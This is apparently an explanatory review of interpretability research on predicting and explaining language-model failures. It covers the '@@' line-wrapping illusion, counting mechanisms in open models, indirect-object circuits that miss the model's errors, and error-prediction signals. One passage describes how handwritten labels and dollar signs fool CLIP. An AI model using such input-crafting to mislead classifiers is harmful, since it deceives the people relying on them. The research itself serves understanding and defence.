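The `@@` result meets the definition of a novel prediction. The researchers had seen the heads attend to `@@` in diffs, but they had not used any failure in prose to build their account of counting. They say they worked out what the string might do before they inserted it. The mechanism implied that particular heads would shift their attention and that the newline would become less likely. They checked the shift in attention as well as the output, and it is harder to guess both by luck than to guess the output alone.

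Gurnee and colleagues found the other disruptive strings by trying 180 candidates, and nothing they report suggests that they named `}}` or `||` in advance. The correlation with distraction supports their explanation, but they found it after they had the results.

The prediction was only that the probability of a line break would fall below 0.79. Nobody had calculated by how much. If the count restarts in the middle of the current line, it comes out too low, so the model should be less likely to break the line. The direction also depends on where the marker is. In a line that has already ended, the same mistake would make the recorded width too small, which should lead the model to break the next line sooner.

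How strongly the successful prediction supports the mechanism depends on how well someone could have predicted the failure without it. A person choosing at random among the 180 strings would have had about a 4 per cent chance of picking one of the seven that the researchers list. If the mechanism made the failure 80 per cent likely, the success would multiply the odds of the mechanism over random choice by about 20. But a programmer who knew nothing about attention heads might have reasoned that `@@` looks like code, and that a model which seems to be reading code may stop wrapping prose. If she gave the failure a 40 per cent chance, the same success would only double the odds of the mechanism over her explanation. These percentages are invented for illustration, apart from the 4 per cent, but her explanation is clearly harder to beat than random choice.

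The shift in attention supports the researchers' explanation over the programmer's, but it is not conclusive. `@@` might make the model treat the passage as code, which could separately shift the heads' attention and lower the newline's probability. One could test this by inserting `@@` and preventing the counting heads from attending to it. If the newline prediction recovered, the heads would be responsible for the failure. The researchers do not report such a test.

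The main test and the screen of 180 strings also used the same single passage. The screen shows that `@@` is unusual in that passage, but not how often it would disrupt line breaks in other passages, at other widths, or further from the end of a line. The comparison task gives some reason to think the effect is more general.

### Repeating the work on open models

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders cannot examine the same heads, but they can look for the same mechanism in models with publicly available weights.

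T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) is the broadest attempt. The company's researchers wrapped 1,000 documents to 150 characters per line and measured how often various models predicted a newline in the right place. They also trained probes on each layer to estimate the number of characters since the last newline. The table gives the probe result for the best layer, where an R² of 1 means the probe recovered the count perfectly.

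| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (one model) | 6 |

Most of these models contain a readable count, and in the stronger ones it follows a smooth curve like Haiku's. The count is clearest in later layers, whereas in Haiku the researchers found it in the first two. Size doesn't explain which models succeed. The largest GPT-2 model gets 19.7 per cent of newlines right, while the smaller Pythia-410m gets 63.8 per cent, and T-Tech suspects that training data explains the difference.

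A probe can read the count slightly better in the smaller of the two Pythia models, but that model gets far fewer line breaks right than the larger one. A forecast of its performance based only on the probe would have been badly wrong. T-Tech's measurements are correlational, and its researchers did not insert `@@` or any other distracting string.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B represents the character count as a spring-shaped curve. Ablating the three directions that contain the curve made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect. So this part of the mechanism seems to matter in at least one other model.

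On average, the unaltered model missed the target width by 13.5 characters, and its errors were largest when the lines were wide and it had few earlier lines to learn from. The real curve is noisier than an ideal one. Someone who knew both facts might have predicted that a cleaner curve would remove most of the errors.

That prediction would have partly succeeded if tested by retraining the model, but failed if tested by changing the curve alone. Todd and colleagues trained a copy of the model to bring its curve closer to the ideal shape, without showing it the correct line breaks, and its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. When they copied only the improved curve into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training had evidently changed something else that mattered. Noise in the curve is therefore a poor explanation of most of the original errors, even though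 the model needs the curve to break lines properly.

Todd and colleagues suggest that wide lines cause trouble because training text probably contains few of them, so the model's representation of large counts may be more distorted. They offer this explanation after measuring the errors and describe the errors as consistent with it, so it was fitted to results they already had.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, writes a sentence with a requested number of words. They found three attention heads whose output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. These heads compare position with target length in much the same way as Haiku's boundary heads. Two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

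One experiment by Dunefsky and colleagues suggests where an illusion might work in Llama. They gave the model random strings of equal length between backticks and found that it used the earlier strings to predict where the next should end. When they replaced the internal activity at the earlier closing backticks with activity from a prompt containing shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length. If a closing backtick carries information about length, a stray one might disrupt the count. Backticks were also among the strings that disrupted Haiku. The researchers were studying how widely the mechanism applies rather than how to break it.

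There does not seem to be a published test of the `@@` illusion on an open model. The illusion may not carry over, because other findings about Haiku have not. Lindsey and colleagues reported that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it selects candidate rhymes at the newline before the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for this in open models and found that interventions had an effect only at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme, and not at the newlines.

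### Written labels and an image model

An older case concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and it can classify a photograph by picking the best match from several descriptions.

Goh and colleagues found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This suggested that writing a word on an object might make CLIP classify it as whatever the word names. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also covered a picture of a dog with dollar signs, which activate a neuron that also responds to piggy banks, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

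According to the paper, the researchers found the neurons first and derived the attack from them, so this looks like a novel prediction from internals. However, someone could easily have predicted the result of the label test without studying the neurons. CLIP's developers had already reported that it could read text in images. Anyone who knew this, and knew that CLIP has to settle on one description, could have guessed that a large written word would sometimes determine that description. The dollar signs are a better test of the neurons, because predicting their effect requires linking them to piggy banks, which look nothing like them. Even so, people would think of the link between money and piggy banks without examining a neuron.

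In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found directions in the model's internal activity that they could use to isolate or remove its ability to read. Their finding helps to explain why the labels work, but it did not predict this failure, which was already well known.

### Rare errors in an addition model

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a very small, one-layer transformer to add numbers and found that it handles the digits of the answer in largely separate streams. The model does well on most sums but poorly on rare ones in which a carry has to pass through several columns.

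For example, 55555 + 44444 is 99999, but 55555 + 44445 is 100000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. The model outputs the answer from left to right, so before it outputs the first digit it must work out whether a carry from the last column will reach the first column. A method that examines only each column and its near neighbours will miss a carry that travels this far.

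Such sums are rare in random training data. A carry crosses all five columns only if the last pair of digits adds up to at least 10 (probability 0.45) and each of the other four pairs adds up to exactly 9 (probability 0.1 each). The combined probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045, or about one sum in 22,000. A model could therefore fail on nearly all of these sums and still have an excellent average score.

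Someone who had worked out the separate streams could have made a novel prediction that 55555 + 44445 was a likely failure before running it. But in their summary, Quirke and Barez describe identifying a rare case with high error and then explaining it, so it is safer to treat their account as fitted to a failure they had already seen. Their detailed explanation may well be right. A fresh test would be to derive from it how the error rate should change with the number of columns a carry has to cross, and then measure that in a newly trained model.

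### Other work from 2026

Most recent research on internals and failure also starts with failures that have already happened. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for features that GPT-2 Small's mistakes have in common when it chooses the wrong name to finish a sentence. Any explanation based on these features is fitted to known mistakes. Earlier researchers had instead started from a known circuit for this task and used it to design misleading sentences.

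The same is true of errors by agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as operating a web browser. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) starts from a known type of error, in which an agent refers to an element that is not on the web page. It notes that most successful explanations of internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. Line breaking is one such narrow task. Gurnee and colleagues chose it partly because models do it well and a program can check every answer. Neither advantage remains when an agent has to book a flight on an unfamiliar website.

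Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should use a model's internals to decide which failures to look for before its release. They return to the translator that has to give "the doctor" a gender, and imagine that nobody has yet noticed gender bias in translation. In their example, an investigator finds that the model's representations of gender and profession overlap, and so writes test sentences about female doctors, although the training data contains no such sentences. The procedure is close to the one that led to `@@`, but the example is hypothetical. Lee and colleagues also rate four common families of interpretability methods on whether they produce predictive claims, and give none a rating better than "maybe".

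## Do circuits that reproduce correct answers also reproduce errors?

Circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers often don't reproduce its errors. A circuit can agree with the model on nearly every question the model gets right, yet correctly answer most of the questions the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found this in several models and tasks in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Their most detailed evidence comes from choosing the right name to finish a sentence, a task researchers have studied in one small model since 2022.

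### Choosing the right name

Most readers would finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Choosing Mary, the indirect object, over John, the subject, is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task. On 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

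A three-step procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads carries out this procedure. To find it, they replaced one head's contribution with what the same head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. After finding the heads that affected the output directly, they looked for the earlier heads that fed into those.

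Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first one and pass on its position, which signals that the name has already occurred. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, send a similar signal by another route. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use these signals to make later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads, called name movers, copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

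The circuit also contains heads that lower the model's preference for the right name, and backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. When the researchers removed all three name movers, that preference fell by only 5 per cent.

They measured that preference with the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. It is positive when the right name is more probable. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

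### Removing everything else

Researchers usually validate a circuit by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences from the same template with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in these sentences, so the averages contain no information about the answer, but they preserve the grammar, including that a name should come next.

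With only the circuit intact, the average logit difference in favour of the right name was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues call this kind of match faithfulness. They also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to give similar results when the same heads are removed from both. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found one that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original 3.56.

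Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers ablate the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads. The circuit's median score rose well above 100 per cent, which means it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Even with the original method, they found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sampled a million pairs of inputs and found that the largest differences between the circuit's outputs and the model's were more than five standard deviations from the mean.

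Circuits can also overfit the examples that researchers use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues point out in *Certified Circuits* (2026) that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can produce a noticeably different circuit. They ran the search on many random subsets of the examples and kept the components that most of the searches found. On language tasks, including this one, these circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary circuits and were at least as accurate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan found in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that when researchers had checked an image model's circuit only on sample images, tiny changes to an input could make the circuit disagree with the model.

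### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

GPT-2 small gets more than 99 per cent of these sentences right, so a test on typical sentences includes very few errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences by whether the full model had answered correctly, and scored the two groups separately. They scored a circuit on whether it made the same choice as the model, so if the model wrongly chose "John", the circuit had to choose "John" too.

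The model made errors on 884 of 100,000 test sentences. Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on all 884 of those sentences and on 10,000 that the model got right. They tested the 26-head circuit and circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC deletes a connection if the output barely changes without it, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. All three are designed to find circuits whose output probabilities match the model's, which favours circuits that reproduce its errors as well as its correct answers.

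The table gives each circuit's agreement with the model under two kinds of ablation. Resample ablation takes the replacement activity from a single sentence with three different names, while mean ablation averages the activity over many such sentences.

| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation: model right | Mean ablation: model wrong | Resample ablation: model right | Resample ablation: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
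| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. A third method, which replaces the missing activity with constants trained to imitate the full model, did little better, with agreement on errors ranging from 8.1 to 44.0 per cent.

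There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit answers correctly on about 85 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

The pattern does not always hold. Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer model that fills in the documentation for a short piece of Python code by choosing the next argument name from 14 candidates. The model gets 35 per cent of the test prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, a hand-built circuit of eight heads matched 77.1 per cent of the model's correct answers and 35.8 per cent of its errors. Using resampling instead cut the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, but mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2 per cent. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections matched slightly more of the errors (69.4 per cent) than of the correct answers (65.6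 per cent).

They also used EAP-IG to find circuits in larger models, using a subtraction task and science questions from the ARC benchmark. The circuits contained between 0.1 and 100 per cent of a model's connections. For Gemma-2 2B on the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.4 per cent of its errors. Errors made up 38 per cent of the examples used to find this circuit, so their rarity cannot fully explain the gap.

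Circuits might also fail to reproduce errors because errors tend to be close calls, which any small difference between circuit and model could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. In some of the ARC results, the gap in agreement between the two shrank or disappeared. For the 26-head circuit it hardly changed. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9 per cent of the matched correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors, so close calls don't explain why it fails to reproduce the model's errors.

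### How an average hides the errors

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A circuit that always gives the right answer agrees with the model on 95 questions. A second circuit that reproduces all 5 errors but differs from the model on 5 of its correct answers also agrees on 95, although only the second reproduces any of the model's errors.

Averaging the logit difference hides even more. Say the model's logit difference is +4 on each of the 95 correct answers and −1 on each of the 5 errors. Its average is (95 × 4 − 5 × 1) / 100 = 3.75. Now suppose a circuit's logit difference is +3.8 on the first group and +1 on the second. The circuit gets every question right, so it reproduces none of the model's errors. But its average is (95 × 3.8 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 3.66, which makes it 3.66 / 3.75 = 97.6 per cent faithful by the usual measure.

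Errors are even rarer in the names task. If we weight the 26-head circuit's results by how often GPT-2 small is right and wrong, the circuit and the model agree on about 98.8 per cent of sentences. If the circuit copied every error, agreement would rise only to about 99.5 per cent. The overall figure alone would therefore give a reader little reason to suspect a problem.

### Necessary but not sufficient

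Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on errors separately, and they call such agreement a necessary but not sufficient test. It is necessary because a circuit that outputs "Mary" where the model wrongly outputs "John" lacks whatever produced "John", so it cannot explain that error even if it explains the correct answers.

Reproducing a model's errors is not sufficient to show that we understand the model, because a circuit can copy errors for the wrong reason. If we add a fixed bonus to the subject's name, the circuit will choose that name more often and so reproduce more of the model's mistakes, although the bonus need not correspond to anything in the model. In one experiment, this crude adjustment recovered at least as many errors as using replacement activity from sentences the model gets wrong.

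To find out what the 26-head circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add. They chose 63 additions that reproduced known errors without losing many correct answers. Each addition restores a head at one position in the sentence. Because they had fitted the enlarged circuit to those errors, they tested it on 26,000 sentences kept out of the search. The model got 225 of these wrong.

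The original circuit reproduced 32 of the 225 errors (14.2 per cent), and the enlarged one reproduced 169 (75.1 per cent). Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors, and a fixed bonus for the subject's name reproduced 20.4 per cent. The improvement therefore depended on which heads the researchers restored.

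The researchers then traced how the added heads produce errors. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the model wrongly prefers "Courtney" to "Sara". They kept the sentence the same but gave the added heads the information they would have received if the object had been a snack. This substitution restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

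Holding the S-inhibition heads at their earlier output removed the correction in 68 of those 107 cases. The object seems to cause errors partly by weakening the suppression of the subject's name. In another set of cases, heads in the first layer altered the model's representation of the correct name, which made the name movers less likely to retrieve it.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* also found that the object matters. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3 per cent of sentences in which someone gave away "the keys", but on only 7.5 per cent of sentences that used one of seven other objects. The study counted any answer except the right name as a failure, including words that were not names, so its error rates are much higher than Zhang and colleagues'.

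### A failure designed from the circuit

Wang and colleagues had already used their account to design passages on which the model should fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should have trouble when both names repeat. One test passage begins with John and Mary going to the store, adds "Mary had a good day", and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The second step of the procedure would discard both John and Mary, leaving no name to output.

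An extra sentence might confuse the model for other reasons, so they also tested passages in which it mentioned John instead.

| Passages | Average logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

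Repeating the indirect object made the model rank the wrong name above the right one about 33 times as often, while repeating the subject made this error slightly less common. The extra sentence alone therefore did not cause the errors.

The prediction was risky in that someone who thought language models favour recently mentioned names would have predicted the opposite, because the passage mentions Mary again just before the final sentence. But someone who had never looked inside the model could have guessed that it picks whichever name occurs less often. That rule fits the standard sentences too, and it also implies that the model will have difficulty when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

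The model also did better than the three-step procedure suggests. If it discarded both names and then guessed between them, it would prefer the wrong one about half the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) goes further and tests passages that mention Mary three times and John twice. If the model suppressed the name that occurs most often, it should prefer "John" in these passages. On average it still preferred "Mary", although repeating the right name weakened that preference, as the account predicts. The logit difference was 1.23, compared with 2.12 when both names occurred twice and 3.48 on standard sentences.

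### The circuit avoids the failure it predicted

Nainani and colleagues also ran the 26-head circuit by itself, ablating the rest of the model in the usual way. The circuit did better than the full model on the passages where the circuit was expected to fail.

| Passages | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | none added |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
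| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The figures are average logit differences. On the last kind of passage the circuit's score was 259 per cent of the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the validation procedure. Standard sentences don't repeat "Mary", so the circuit includes no connection that could carry a signal from a second "Mary". When they tested the circuit on the new passages, the ablation removed that signal but left the one from the second "John". The circuit therefore suppressed "John" every time and gave the right answer. In the full model, some of the same heads respond about equally to both repeated names.

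Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" was enough to bring the difficulty back, and the passages with a third "Mary" needed 20. The researchers did not have to add any heads. Wang and colleagues had identified heads that the model also uses on the new passages, but they fitted their list of connections to sentences in which only one name repeats.

The successful prediction came from the description that the heads detect and suppress repeated names. That description applies to any name that occurs twice. Anyone who had instead run the circuit on these passages would have predicted that the model would answer them well.

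The same description does not predict any of the errors that Zhang and colleagues collected, because each of their sentences repeats exactly one name, and the three-step procedure always answers such sentences correctly. When GPT-2 small gets one wrong, something other than the pattern of repetition, such as the word "bone", must be responsible. Mean ablation removes much of that influence from the circuit, because it replaces the activity of the other heads with an average over sentences about many different objects.

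The circuit's results don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues designed a failure by changing how often each name occurs, which is the one thing their account describes. The model's ordinary errors occur without that change.

### Was the circuit meant to explain errors?

A defender of the 26-head circuit can reply that it was only meant to explain correct answers. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a model responsible for some behaviour, and they give completing this task as an example of a behaviour. An account of how the heart pumps blood can be correct even if it leaves out most causes of heart attacks. Likewise, the circuit may correctly explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name even if other parts of the model sometimes interfere.

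Miller and colleagues give this defence some support, arguing that the choice of ablation helps define what a circuit is supposed to do. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Setting the other heads' outputs to zero would remove this information, so a circuit would need to include the parts that supply it. On this view, a researcher who uses mean ablation has chosen to exclude whatever the object contributes through the other heads, and should not expect the circuit to reproduce those effects.

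This is a reasonable defence of Wang and colleagues' claim, especially since they reported that the circuit had failed the hardest completeness tests. It works less well for the automated circuits, because the methods that found them are designed to match the model's whole output, including its errors. Accepting the defence also limits the circuit's usefulness. Wang and colleagues list predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and fixing errors among the reasons to study mechanisms, but an engineer cannot work out from an explanation of success alone which ordinary sentences the model will get wrong.

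## Do internal mechanisms foretell errors better than other signals?

A mechanism that explains only a model's correct answers can still help people spot its errors. If the model usually reaches the right answer by using the mechanism, it is more likely to be wrong on inputs where the mechanism fails. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. When they changed the wording or format of the model's tasks, a signal taken from the mechanism predicted errors better on average than the model's confidence or an ordinary probe did. Most of that advantage came from a few of the changes.

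### Three kinds of signal

The simplest signal is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the tokens it outputs. In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with a probability of 0.9 would be right 90 per cent of the time. Real models are less well calibrated, especially on unfamiliar text. Huang and colleagues measured confidence over the first few tokens of the reply and, separately, over only the tokens that contain the answer.

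The second kind of signal comes from a probe trained to tell prompts the model answers correctly from prompts it gets wrong. Researchers commonly give the probe the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. Huang and colleagues call such a choice causal-agnostic, because it does not require knowing what the model uses that activity for. They also trained probes at background positions, which play no part in the known mechanism.

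The third kind uses activity that plays a known causal role in producing the answer. An ordinary probe can be trained on this activity, but Huang and colleagues also introduced two other methods. Value probing trains a classifier to identify a value that the mechanism computes, such as a country, and treats an uncertain result as a warning. Counterfactual simulation, their strongest method, copies that value into other prompts and checks whether it still produces the same answer.

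Counterfactual simulation has an advantage over an ordinary correctness probe when errors are rare, because it needs only prompts the model gets right, while the probe needs examples of the model's errors to train on.

### Moving a country from one prompt to another

One task is to name the country a city is in. The prompt is a short list of cities and their countries, with the last country missing. Earlier research suggested a simple mechanism in which the model reads the city, works out the country, and then outputs it. The country is the intermediate variable, which counterfactual simulation checks in four steps. The cities here are only illustrations.

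1. Find where the model stores the country. Take pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, such as one about Lyon and one about Nairobi. If some part of the activity at the last token of the city's name holds the country, copying that part from the Nairobi prompt into the Lyon prompt should change the answer from "France" to "Kenya". A training program adjusts its choice of directions in the activity until such swaps work as often as possible. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, and the best place was around layers 13 and 14.
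2. Run the model on a new prompt, for instance one about Cusco with the labels "city" and "country" in another language. Record the model's answer, say "Peru", and the activity along the chosen directions.
3. Copy that activity into several verified prompts, meaning ones that the model is known to answer correctly. Leave everything else in those prompts as it was.
4. Count how many of the verified prompts now produce "Peru".

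The copying step is a small piece of algebra. Let **h** be the list of numbers at the relevant position, and let *Q* be a matrix whose rows are the chosen directions. Then *Q*ᵀ*Q***h** is the part of **h** that lies along those directions, and the altered activity is

**h**(altered) = **h**(verified) − *Q*ᵀ*Q***h**(verified) + *Q*ᵀ*Q***h**(new)

Suppose **h** had only two numbers and the first stored the country. If the verified prompt gave (2, 5) and the new prompt gave (7, 1), the altered activity would be (7, 5).

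The score for a new prompt *x* is the share of verified prompts whose answers follow the transplant:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ 1[*aᵢ*(*x*) = *a*(*x*)]

Here *k* is the number of verified prompts, *a*(*x*) is the model's answer to the new prompt, and *aᵢ*(*x*) is its answer to the *i*-th verified prompt after the transplant. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If 18 of 20 verified prompts switch to "Peru", the score is 0.9.

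Using many verified prompts averages out the effects of their wording. A high score means that the stored country is enough to produce the answer across different prompts. A low score suggests that the model reached "Peru" in another way, perhaps through something specific to the new prompt, so there is less reason to trust the answer. Calculating the score does not require knowing which country Cusco is in.

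A second version of the method compares the probabilities of the first few output tokens. It is easier to set up because it doesn't need a program to extract the answer from the reply.

### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways that were meant to leave the task itself the same.

- **Prices.** The model says whether an item's price falls between two others. The researchers changed the currency symbol, or added typos and abbreviations such as "b/t" for "between".
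- **Names.** This is the task of choosing the name that has not been repeated. They replaced common American names with those of Chinese poets, or rewrote the sentence as a story followed by a question.
- **Cities.** They changed the language of the labels, or put two cities from Suriname in the example records before asking about a city elsewhere.
- **Multiple choice.** The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They labelled the options Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta instead of A to D, or added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A".
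- **Harry Potter.** An instruction tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, and a user then asks which book a passage comes from. Naming the book counts as an error. They used longer passages, or reworded the question.

The researchers selected changes that made the model less accurate. The drop ranged from one percentage point for the longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for the names task rewritten as a story. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The researchers scored every signal by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one.

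The table gives each signal's average over the five tasks, first on familiar prompts and then on the changed ones. The row for counterfactual simulation uses the version that compares extracted answers.

| Signal | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at background positions | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
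| Probe where the mechanism stores its variable | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On familiar prompts, an ordinary probe at the last token does nearly as well as counterfactual simulation, and it does better on the price task (0.955 against 0.907). A researcher who tested only familiar prompts would have little reason to use the mechanism. But on the changed prompts, the probe's average drops by 0.17, compared with 0.04 for counterfactual simulation.

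The paper's introduction reports that counterfactual simulation improves the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. This seems to mean percentage points, since counterfactual simulation averages 0.862 on the changed prompts, about 0.139 above the best single rival, confidence in the first tokens, at 0.723. The relative improvement would be about 19 per cent.

### Wins, near-ties and losses

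For each change, the next table compares counterfactual simulation with the confidence score or causal-agnostic probe that did best. A gap of less than 0.05 counts as a near-tie.

| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Best rival | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese poets | 0.997 | 0.767 (confidence) | +0.230 | win |
| Prices: currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 (confidence) | +0.225 | win |
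| Cities: examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.858 (last-token probe) | +0.073 | win |
| Names: story and question | 0.815 | 0.749 | +0.066 | win |
| Multiple choice: extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 (confidence) | +0.040 | near-tie |
| Prices: typos | 0.875 | 0.840 (last-token probe) | +0.035 | near-tie |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.772 | 0.739 (confidence) | +0.033 | near-tie |
| Cities: language of labels | 0.939 | 0.908 (confidence) | +0.031 | near-tie |
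| Multiple choice: option labels | 0.765 | 0.784 (last-token probe) | −0.019 | near-tie |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.860 | 0.931 (confidence) | −0.071 | loss |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation leads on eight of the ten changes. Four of those leads are small, each less than one and a half times the larger standard deviation across their three data samples. Most of the overall advantage comes from the two largest leads. On the other eight changes, the average lead over the best rival is about 0.02.

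This comparison puts counterfactual simulation at a disadvantage, because its rival is the best of six signals, chosen after the results were known. Someone who had to choose a signal in advance could easily choose badly. Confidence in the answer tokens is the best signal of all for longer Harry Potter passages, at 0.931, but it scores 0.491 when the question is reworded, slightly worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation never falls below 0.76.

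The near-perfect score on Chinese names calls for some caution. The variable in that task is whether the right name came first or second, and Huang and colleagues write that its value can be inferred from either the new prompt or the model's answer. Inferring it from the prompt amounts to solving the task, which a short program can do for repeated names but nobody could do for a question whose answer they don't know.

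Training the same kind of probe at two locations is a cleaner test of whether causal knowledge helps. In the price, name and city tasks, the mechanism stores its variable somewhere other than the last token. Across the six changes in those tasks, probes at the causal location average 0.81, while probes at the last token average 0.70. In the other two tasks, the variable is stored at the last token, so the probe meant to work without causal knowledge is also reading causal activity, and the two probes score almost the same.

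### Mild and severe changes

Huang and colleagues repeated the Suriname test with example cities from six other countries. The table shows five of the seven countries, with the best of the four confidence scores for each.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
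| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With examples from Vietnam, the model is about as accurate as on familiar prompts, and its confidence predicts its errors as well as counterfactual simulation does. As the examples reduce accuracy more, confidence predicts errors less well, while counterfactual simulation does about as well as before. The main comparison used only Suriname, the country of the seven whose examples reduced accuracy most, so it shows the method's largest advantage on this kind of change. But people most need a warning in cases like this, where accuracy has fallen.

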